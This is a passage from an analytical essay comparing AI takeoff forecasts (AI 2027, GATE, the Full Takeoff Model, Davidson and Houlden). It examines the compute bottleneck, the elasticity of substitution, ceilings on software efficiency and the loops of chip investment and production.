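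The sceptics accept that AI researchers would use chips better than people do. They argue that this gain eventually runs out, and that progress then slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, expresses this objection algebraically and then argues against it.

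### How the production function sets the maximum speed

The algebra uses a standard formula from economics for combining two inputs. If L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both measured relative to today, then

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves give labour and compute equal weight, so a 1% increase in either currently has the same effect. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

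elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

maximum pace = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

An elasticity of 0.5 means ρ is −1, so the pace of research can at most double. An elasticity of 0.83 means ρ is −0.2, and the maximum is 2^5, or 32, times today's pace. As the elasticity approaches 1, ρ approaches zero and the maximum grows without limit. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which is the form Davidson and Houlden use.

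| Elasticity (ρ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 3 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so he considers the value of 1 in his own models a bit too high. In the Forethought note he argues that the choice within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table, it seems to matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes three times faster at an elasticity of 1 than at 0.83, and full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it starts with 900 times the labour.

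### Estimates of the elasticity

The Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection had no estimate for AI research, so they used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing. That would limit the speed-up to about 6 times. Other economic estimates imply limits from 2 to about 100 times.

Davidson gives these figures little weight. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And they mostly cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, which brings the elasticity closer to 1. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI to manage this in days or weeks. He also finds the tighter limits implausible, because a limit of six would mean that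 trillions of superintelligent researchers could make today's software progress only six times faster.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from AI companies' own behaviour. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The more easily a company can replace staff with chips, the more chips per employee it will buy when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

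Their result depends on what counts as an input. With raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, and there is no maximum speed. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so Whitfill and Wu also tried counting how many of those a company could afford. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper over the decade, while frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew.

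The data for the frontier version are too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why the equation fits almost perfectly.

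Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the ratio were off by different factors in different years.

The estimate for raw compute is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Because 0.89 is below 1, it would limit the speed-up to roughly 300 times, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The standard error is 0.10, so the lower estimate is also compatible with no limit.

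Research from 2026 hasn't settled this question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves experiment compute to future research. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could avoid many of the problems with company data.

### Where the models get their initial speed-ups

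Without a reliable estimate of the elasticity, takeoff modellers have relied on small surveys, lists of possible gains and simple formulas. Kokotajlo and Lifland use two informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median researcher expected to work between 1.2 and 2 times faster with ten times the compute. Six AI safety researchers who answered a poll on Slack gave a median of 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, the same six expected to work at a median of 60% of their current speed, with answers ranging from 20% to no slowdown for theoretical work.

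Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, because research at leading AI companies probably depends more on compute. They then imagined that every researcher works 30 times faster on the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of a researcher's own time. Extending the 40% from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one gives

0.4^(log10(30)) ≈ 0.26

They report this as 22%, apparently by mistake, and multiply it by 30 to get a speed-up of about 7. The correct figure gives nearly 8, and the six researchers' actual median of 60% would have given 14. Lifland would also raise the 7 to about 10 because AI researchers don't sleep, but Kokotajlo prefers to keep it at 7.

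This calculation assumes that every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion, which is true only if the elasticity is 1. It therefore assumes that research has no maximum speed, and the polls are too imprecise to check that. With equal weights, losing nine tenths of the compute would reduce research to 32% of its current speed at an elasticity of 1, 28% at 0.83 and 18% at 0.5, while the six answers ranged from 20% to 100%. If anything, the Slack poll suggests there is a limit. At an elasticity of 1, people who would slow to 60% with a tenth of the compute should go 67% faster with ten times as much, but the median respondent expected to go only 18% faster.

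Davidson and Houlden calculate a speed-up from their equation. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace of research by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because labour accounts for half of research input. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of their work is duplicated. Together these make research about 15 times faster.

Davidson and Houlden also use the five interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on. The interviewees' overall estimates averaged 5 times, but when they estimated each source of improvement separately, the products of those estimates averaged 14 times. Davidson and Houlden double both figures to get the speed-up of software alone.

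| Estimate | Evidence | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Their own list of gains | 5 |
| Researchers 30 times faster, Kokotajlo and Lifland | Polls of 185 and 6 people | 7 |
| The same, with 30 times as many researchers | The polls, plus a guess of 3 times for the larger numbers | 21 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland | A longer list of gains | 417, which they rejected |
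| Superhuman AI researcher, final figure | The polls, 5 interviews, and a survey of 8 people about the best researchers | 25 |
| ASARA, overall estimate | 5 interviews | 10 |
| ASARA, separate gains multiplied | The same 5 interviews | 28 |
| ASARA, simple formula | Davidson and Houlden's equation | 15 |
| ASARA, final range | Davidson and Houlden's judgement | 2 to 32, median 8 |

Estimates built from lists of separate gains are the highest, probably because the gains overlap. For example, stopping a failed experiment early saves less if someone has already made the experiment smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 417 by starting from the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and applying seven more factors, including 2 to 8 times for the better judgement that comes from having more researchers and 1.5 to 5 times for having smarter ones. The 5 comes from a similar list, and they acknowledge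 that the implausibility of 417 is a reason to think the 5 is too high as well.

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of their own estimates, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easiest improvements. That median is also close to what a moderate bottleneck would produce. If the elasticity were 0.83 instead of 1, the same increase in labour would speed up research 7.5 times instead of 15. The bottleneck therefore matters more after the initial jump, where their simulation still assumes an elasticity of 1.

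### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labour and the number of experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters how well one can substitute for the other.

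A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are useful, and that a company with fixed chips can't run more of them. In the Forethought note, Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. But research staff grew more slowly than compute over that period, so this record doesn't show what would happen if labour suddenly outgrew compute by a factor of 900.

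A fixed supply of experiment compute could determine whether progress accelerates at all. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r is 1.2, and labour accounts for half of research input. Suppose the elasticity is 0.83 and the number of useful experiments is fixed. Once AI has taken over the research, labour is so plentiful that another 1% of it raises research input by only 0.25%, rather than 0.5%. That halves r to 0.6, and progress slows after the initial jump. If every doubling of software also doubles the number of useful experiments, r rises to 2.4. The true value is probably between the two, because Davidson and Houlden's measure of software includes gains in ability that don't reduce the compute each experiment needs.

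Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from such experiments, approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments. Davidson argues that developers need only one of these routes to work, and would choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. However, evidence that algorithms improve efficiency more at large scales than at small ones suggests that some of the most valuable improvements would look unimpressive in a small experiment.

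Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year without more hardware.

### Better-chosen experiments

Some critics of *AI 2027* make the bottleneck argument with Amdahl's law, which gives a computer program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster. They argue that if gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Amdahl's law is the formula above with an elasticity of 0.5 and, in this example, a weight of 10% on the fixed task.

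Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes researchers will keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. For example, synthetic data could replace much of the data from people. More importantly, if AI with better research taste picks experiments that are N times as valuable, research goes N times faster.

The reply is correct, and it means that the maximum speed depends on taste. Better taste has the same effect as more compute, so it multiplies K in the formula and raises the maximum in proportion. If unlimited labour with today's taste could speed up research 32 times, ten times better taste would raise the maximum to 320, above the multiplier of 250 that *AI 2027* gives the superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that system to need about a tenth of the compute the best human would need to make the same progress. They think taste could eventually improve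 at least a thousandfold, but this is a guess based on how much human researchers differ.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill in the same unit. It gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder, which was the same in every run, ran the experiments on a single H100 with up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. A model scores 2 if it matches that attempt with half the chip time.

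The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the top score has doubled about every three months. If that continued, models would reach a tenfold advantage over these experts in a little over six months.

That tenfold advantage might not carry over to research at a leading company. The *TasteVal* problems fit on one chip and can be scored quickly and reliably, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their use of compute, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no major component that was new to the literature in any of 540 final submissions.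 Models may therefore be getting better at using known methods efficiently without getting much better at finding the new ideas that a long takeoff would need.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace compute. They made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results and decided beforehand when to abandon an experiment. This cost 53% more and got 1.38 times as much out of its chips, but the 95% interval for that gain, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

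If an AI could predict an experiment's result accurately enough, it wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest guess is that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because results vary at random. The best models have closed about half the gap in error between the simplest guess and a perfect forecaster. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

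## How much AI software can improve before it hits limits

Better research taste and more efficient experiments help only while there are improvements left to find. No software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert, as Davidson and Houlden point out, so software progress on a fixed supply of chips must eventually stop. Many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, according to Erdil and colleagues in *GATE*.

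The equations also need a limit, because any r that stays above 1 makes software infinitely good in a finite time. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, the first doubling takes 11.4 days and each later one takes 3.4% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together take

11.4 / 0.034 ≈ 335 days

or about eleven months. If r is below 1, software never becomes infinitely good, but it still improves forever, only more and more slowly. Modellers avoid both results by setting a ceiling and making progress fade as software approaches it.

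### Where the models put the ceiling

By default, GATE limits improvements in software efficiency to a factor of 10^4. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) allows a factor of 10^12. Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. *AI 2027* has no explicit ceiling.

These figures have different starting points. GATE counts from the start of 2025. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures software against 2020 algorithms, and Davidson and Houlden count from the arrival of ASARA, which has no fixed date. To make the figures comparable, the table assumes that software gained half an OOM a year from 2020 to 2024 and will gain another three OOMs before AI takes over research around 2030. Davidson and Houlden use the same three OOMs when they start their own simulation earlier.

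| Model | Published ceiling | Counted from | Left at the start of 2025 | Left when AI takes over research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 4 OOMs (range 1.7 to 8) | Start of 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 12 OOMs | 2020 algorithms | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Software intelligence explosion model | 6 to 16 OOMs | ASARA | 9 to 19 | 6 to 16 |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | None | | | |

The Full Takeoff Model's (FTM's) limit of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software improvement looks slightly higher than Davidson and Houlden's midpoint of 11, but it leaves 4.5 fewer OOMs for the period after automation. GATE leaves almost none for that period, though it would have about three OOMs left if AI took over research in 2027, as in *AI 2027*.

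Erdil and colleagues give three rough arguments for the ceiling in *GATE*, and two of them point to a much higher one. The first argument uses a theoretical minimum for the size of an image classifier. It suggests that one of the best classifiers, which took 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, might have needed only 10^11, ten OOMs less. The second, which they attribute to Davidson, compares AI with the brain. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, twelve OOMs less than the 10^36 that Davidson assumed for training AI to do every cognitive task. The gap shrinks to about eight OOMs with the 2 × 10^32 FLOP in the later update of his model.

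Only the third argument gives four OOMs. Algorithms have improved by about that much since 2014, and Erdil and colleagues think they will probably improve by as much again. But if that is more likely than not, the median ceiling must be higher than four OOMs. This mismatch arises partly because GATE's ceiling covers only the current paradigm of deep learning. Erdil and colleagues call the number highly speculative, and they give it as 10^4 in one part of their paper and 10^5 in another. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10^4 far too low.

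### The comparison with human learning

Davidson and Houlden also use the human brain as a reference point, but they expect software to become much more efficient than the brain. They assume that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP and that, once trained, it matches a human expert who uses the same amount of computing. Since a person needs only 10^24 FLOP to become an expert, ASARA's training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They call this a toy calculation and widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

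Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same method but assumes a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which makes the gap five orders of magnitude. The gap depends on this assumption because automated researchers that initially use compute less efficiently have more room to improve.

To estimate how far learning could improve beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden multiply seven possible gains.

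| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data, since a human life is too short to train a brain fully | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material, such as demonstrations by superhuman experts | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 |
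| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Direct exchange of internal states between copies, instead of language | 3 to 10 |

The low ends multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. This reduction of about 4 OOMs is as large as GATE's entire ceiling. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

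The first row has by far the widest range. Its estimate relies on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which says that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but at one data point a second it receives only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a model could match a brain's abilities with 4 to 5 OOMs less training compute. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a different rule. The gain is also smaller if a second of experience counts as many data points.

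It is also unclear how much these OOMs would improve AI's abilities. Davidson and Houlden treat them as gains in ability from a fixed amount of training. But the data calculation, like the comparison between ASARA and a human expert, estimates how much less training would produce the same ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's objection to measuring efficiency "down" therefore applies to the ceiling as well as to r.

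No measured gain in AI software comes close to this size. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a two-OOM reduction, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Hardware has improved more. The cost of a transistor fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but early transistors were much further behind biology than AI is now. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". The low end of their estimate is the most defensible because it requires only that AI catch up with human learning and then improve on it by about four more OOMs, but even that is mostly guesswork.

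### Why progress slows long before the ceiling

Because Davidson and Houlden lower r in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 after this share of the distance in OOMs:

1 − 1 / (starting value of r)

If r starts at 1.2 and software can improve by 11 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) before it hits limits, progress starts to slow after one sixth of those, or 1.8 OOMs, when software has improved about 70-fold.

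The table follows this case with their other median inputs. Each OOM counts as a year of overall progress, or eight doublings of software.

| Progress since automation | r | Time since automation | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | None | 11 days |
| 1.8 OOMs | 1 | 4.6 months | 9 days |
| 3.6 OOMs | 0.8 | 9 months | 11 days |
| 6.1 OOMs | 0.5 | 2.4 years | 3 months |
| 8 OOMs | 0.3 | Decades | More than 15 years |

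Progress never gets more than about a third faster than it was just after automation. After six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of improvement, it has slowed to the pace human researchers kept up before automation, with almost half of the 11 OOMs still remaining. With a fixed supply of chips, the last three OOMs are practically out of reach, so the effective ceiling is closer to 8 OOMs than 11.

GATE has a similar rule. It multiplies software's growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains. With the default ceiling, this alone halves the growth rate by the time software has improved a hundredfold.

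Nobody has evidence that returns decline in a straight line, and Davidson and Houlden say that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall much sooner if further gains require huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one OOM of the ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2 for the first ten OOMs, software would improve by that much in about ten months, and by then it would be doubling every 17 hours. The shape of the decline can therefore matter more than whether the ceiling is several OOMs higher.

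A higher starting value of r also delays the slowdown. With *AI 2027*'s estimate of 4, r would stay above 1 for three quarters of the way to the ceiling, or more than eight of the 11 OOMs. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary of their argument, Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect r to fall below 1 so quickly that software improves less than tenfold. On the straight-line assumption, r would fall below 1 that early if it started at 1.2 and the ceiling were six OOMs away, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. If r started at 4, the ceiling would have to be only 1.3 OOMs away. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they expect r to remain significantly above 1, so the disagreement is mostly about where r starts.

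### How high the multiplier could go in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence arrives, reaching 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it has to level off somewhere. They put little effort into estimating where, because they think the story would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

Their best guess is that it would go much higher, based on how much human researchers differ. In their survey, the best researcher at a leading company had about three times the research taste of the median one. They think the median researcher there is probably at least three times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, and that most people couldn't do the work at all. The differences don't seem to shrink towards the top, which suggests that the best people aren't close to a limit.

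Kokotajlo and Lifland extend this pattern by analogy to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. They reason similarly that the best possible human researcher might be as far ahead of today's best as today's best are ahead of their ordinary colleagues. A search of a thousand or a million Earths might find someone who needs a tenth as much compute for the same progress, which roughly matches their superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). AI designers could go further, because they can also change the brain's size, its architecture and how it learns.

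The argument makes it unlikely that today's best researcher is at the limit, but it is much weaker evidence of how far away the limit is. Lindy's law describes how long things last, and there is no particular reason to expect ability to follow it. A threefold difference between colleagues is also a small base for a thousandfold extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the reasoning "highly speculative" and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

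A multiplier of a million is less extreme than it sounds, because it compares AI with humans working on the same problems, and humans slow down more than AI does as those problems get harder. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, AI's advantage over a fixed human staff grows as software to the power of 0.3. In the worked case, the multiplier would be about 200,000 after 6.1 OOMs, yet AI would be improving no faster than it did before automation. The multiplier would reach a million after about seven OOMs, well within their range for the ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI will eventually make discoveries that humans never could, for which the multiplier is infinite. They say 1,000,000 can stand for a mixture of these and more ordinary cases.

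Capping the progress multiplier at 1,000 would change AI 2027's forecast very little, even though the forecast gives ASI a multiplier of 2,000. By its formula, the median time for the last step would be about two and a half months instead of two. A ceiling on software would affect the forecast far more through human-only time, which is how long the step would take without AI's help, because faster research doesn't help if the remaining improvements don't exist. AI 2027's estimate of human-only time for the last step partly allows for this, with an upper end of a million years.

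### When the ceiling decides whether superintelligence arrives

By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, going from ASARA to the SIAR takes about six orders of magnitude, and reaching ASI takes about four more. They cite Greenblatt's estimate that six orders of magnitude might turn 30,000 AI researchers, each running at 30 times human speed, into 30 million far more capable ones running at 120 times human speed.

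With GATE's default ceiling, software improvements alone could not get that far. With the FTM's default ceiling, they could just about produce the SIAR, but not ASI. Davidson and Houlden treat every ceiling between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely, so in 40% of their simulations the ceiling is below the 10 OOMs that ASI would require.

Even a ceiling above ten OOMs may not be enough to reach ASI without more compute. In the worked case, which has a ceiling of 11 OOMs, the SIAR arrives after a little over two years, but ASI doesn't arrive within any useful time unless compute grows. Raising the ceiling to 16 OOMs would bring the SIAR forward to about 15 months, because r would fall more slowly. Davidson and colleagues make the same general point that higher limits also give progress more time to accelerate.

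The ceiling matters much less if r starts at 4. With the same 11 OOMs and the same initial speed-up, software would gain ten OOMs in three to four months. This assumes that effective compute doubles at most about once a day, which Davidson and colleagues consider roughly the fastest conceivable pace. ASI would arrive before the slowdown had much effect, and the ceiling would determine only how far AI improved afterwards. *AI 2027* describes a world like this, which is why it could leave the ceiling unspecified.

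If software improvement reaches its limit first, AI could still improve through hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion slows after about three OOMs, and then, over a longer period, AI designs better chips and robots build more of them. They estimate that chip technology could add about six OOMs before it reaches the physical limit on energy efficiency for ordinary computing, and that chip production could add five more using energy captured on Earth. New hardware would probably also allow further software improvements. These gains would begin slowly, delaying significantly superhuman AI until they arrived.

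## Investment, revenue and chip supply during takeoff

When software progress stalls on a fixed supply of chips, more chips can restart it. AI companies earn revenue or attract investors, spend the money on chips, and use the chips to train and run better AI, which earns more. AI could speed this up by designing better chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the chip technology loop. In their chip production loop, AI and robots also build the chip factories.

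### The delay at each step

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Training a new leading model | About 3 months, less for improvements made after training |
| Starting to produce a new chip design | Weeks |
| Producing as many new chips as already exist | About 12 months |
| Building a chip factory and starting production | 1.6 to 2.2 years |

The factory figure comes from the *GATE* paper. The others come from Davidson and colleagues, who base the 12-month figure on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which has doubled about once a year. A company could equip its largest training run sooner by giving that run a larger share of the new chips. Better chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect than better chip designs because suppliers must build them and factories must install them.

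AI will probably also take over work on chips later than software research. Chip engineers mostly work outside AI companies and pass on much of their knowledge in person, so there is less data to train AI on. They also have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots too, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

The delays could shrink during takeoff. In Davidson and colleagues' "rapid" scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to make chips and factories. They note that a fruit-fly population can double in about a day, so biology can already build new brains that quickly. This is weak evidence about chips, as they acknowledge, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

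In the "gradual" scenario, improvements in software and chip design aren't enough to make AI progress accelerate. AI keeps improving at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated factories slowly speed it up. Power would probably be more widely spread, because it would depend on the countries that make chips and can expand their industry quickly, as well as on whoever already owns the most chips.

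### Whether the chip loops would accelerate

Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop would produce accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the work. Their estimates are 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which is the slowest of the three loops.

The 50% for software reflects an r close to 1. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from Davidson's earlier estimate of about 5. They cut this to 3 because only about 60% of the research input is human thinking. They then double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train smarter AI, and lower it to 4 because engineers will already have made the easier discoveries. Finally, they lower it again by an unspecified amount because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. Even without the doubling, r would be about 2 before that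 last cut.

Their argument about chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which already gives an r of 1. Any improvement in robot technology pushes r higher. Scarce raw materials could push it lower, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops would accelerate on its own. The chance would be about 82% if the estimates for the two loops were independent, but the combined figure is lower because both loops could fail for the same reason. For example, extra intelligence might not help much with research in any field. All these percentages ignore regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

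The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could reproduce themselves, whereas automating research alone might not be enough. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* calls the case for acceleration more robust than most people realise, but suggests that the loops outside software may take five to 20 years instead of a few months.

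A small contribution from other industries might shorten that considerably. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as a sign that the feedback loops reinforce one another strongly under these assumptions.

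### How each model supplies chips

| Model | Growth in compute | Effect of AI on chip research |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | None | None |
| Software intelligence explosion model | None | None |
| Full Takeoff Model | Spending rises faster once investors recognise AI's potential | AI does a growing share of the research |
| GATE | A planner chooses the best level of investment, and rapid expansion costs more | AI raises world output, which can pay for more research |
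| AI Futures Model | Follows a path set in advance, which slows | None |

Kokotajlo and Lifland left hardware out of *AI 2027*'s takeoff calculation because better chips take so long to produce at scale. Their colleagues' separate forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives does include compute growth, which slows after 2028 to 2.35x a year, half the earlier rate. In a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, one of the forecasters calls this a quick guess.

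The Full Takeoff Model comes closest to representing the whole loop. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, investors at some point "wake up" to AI's economic potential and start spending more. AI then raises world output, which pays for more chips, and AI also does part of the research that makes each chip better.

GATE has the same links except the last. As with software, only research spending counts toward hardware progress, so a more capable AI doesn't design chips any better. GATE also limits the world's usable compute to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because using more would produce too much heat. This limit is at least nine OOMs above the world's AI compute at the start of 2025, so it would hardly matter during takeoff.

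The AI Futures Project expects compute growth to slow as companies reach limits on investment, chip production and energy. Its model doesn't account for AI loosening those limits by improving chips or enlarging the economy. Lifland adjusts for this by hand, which is part of why he gives a 60% chance of reaching ASI within three years of the automated coder, compared with the model's 43%. His chance of reaching it within one year is only slightly higher than the model's, at 30% compared with 26%.

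### What growing compute does to a forecast

A short calculation supports Lifland's larger adjustment for slower takeoffs. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. With their median inputs, that makes software progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times faster. If a takeoff would last T years on fixed hardware, then with growing hardware it lasts

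ln(1 + gT) / g years

where g is 0.6 times the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor of compute. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, g is 0.55.

| Takeoff on fixed hardware | Compute grows 1.5 times a year | Compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.8 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |
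| 100 years | 13 years | 7.3 years |

*AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast leaves out new chips. This hardly affects the median forecast, because few new chips would arrive during a takeoff of a few months. But it matters a great deal at the slow end, where at least a tenth of the simulations don't reach ASI this century. If compute kept growing, many of those takeoffs would last years or decades. Shortening a 100-year takeoff to seven years, however, would require compute to grow to about 800 times its starting level, and growth could easily slow before reaching that level.

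The table includes only faster software research, but more chips also allow larger training runs. At the higher growth rate, these runs add about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. *AI 2027*'s median takeoff covers ten OOMs in thirteen months by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, so larger runs would add only about 4%. In a slow takeoff, larger runs can make up for software that has stopped improving.

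If r starts at 1.2 and software can improve by at most 11 OOMs, ASI does not arrive in any useful time on fixed hardware. If compute instead grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, ASI arrives after about five and a half years, and the superintelligent AI researcher arrives after a little over one year, compared with two on fixed hardware. The AI Futures Project sees the same pattern in its own simulations, where takeoff sometimes fizzles out until compute has grown further.

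Kokotajlo suggests that the chips companies buy before takeoff may also affect how fast it is. If AI research takes longer to automate, companies will have far more chips by the time it happens, and takeoff could be extremely fast. In both the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, by contrast, takeoff tends to be faster when it starts earlier. Kokotajlo hasn't settled on either view.

The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is close to OpenAI's own forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the forecast implies growth of 2.5 times a year, down from three times a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. They can keep doing so only while other companies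 hold a large share of the world's chips. After that, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more.

### Revenue has grown faster than forecast

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described a very simple way to forecast advanced AI by extrapolating AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. The leading companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

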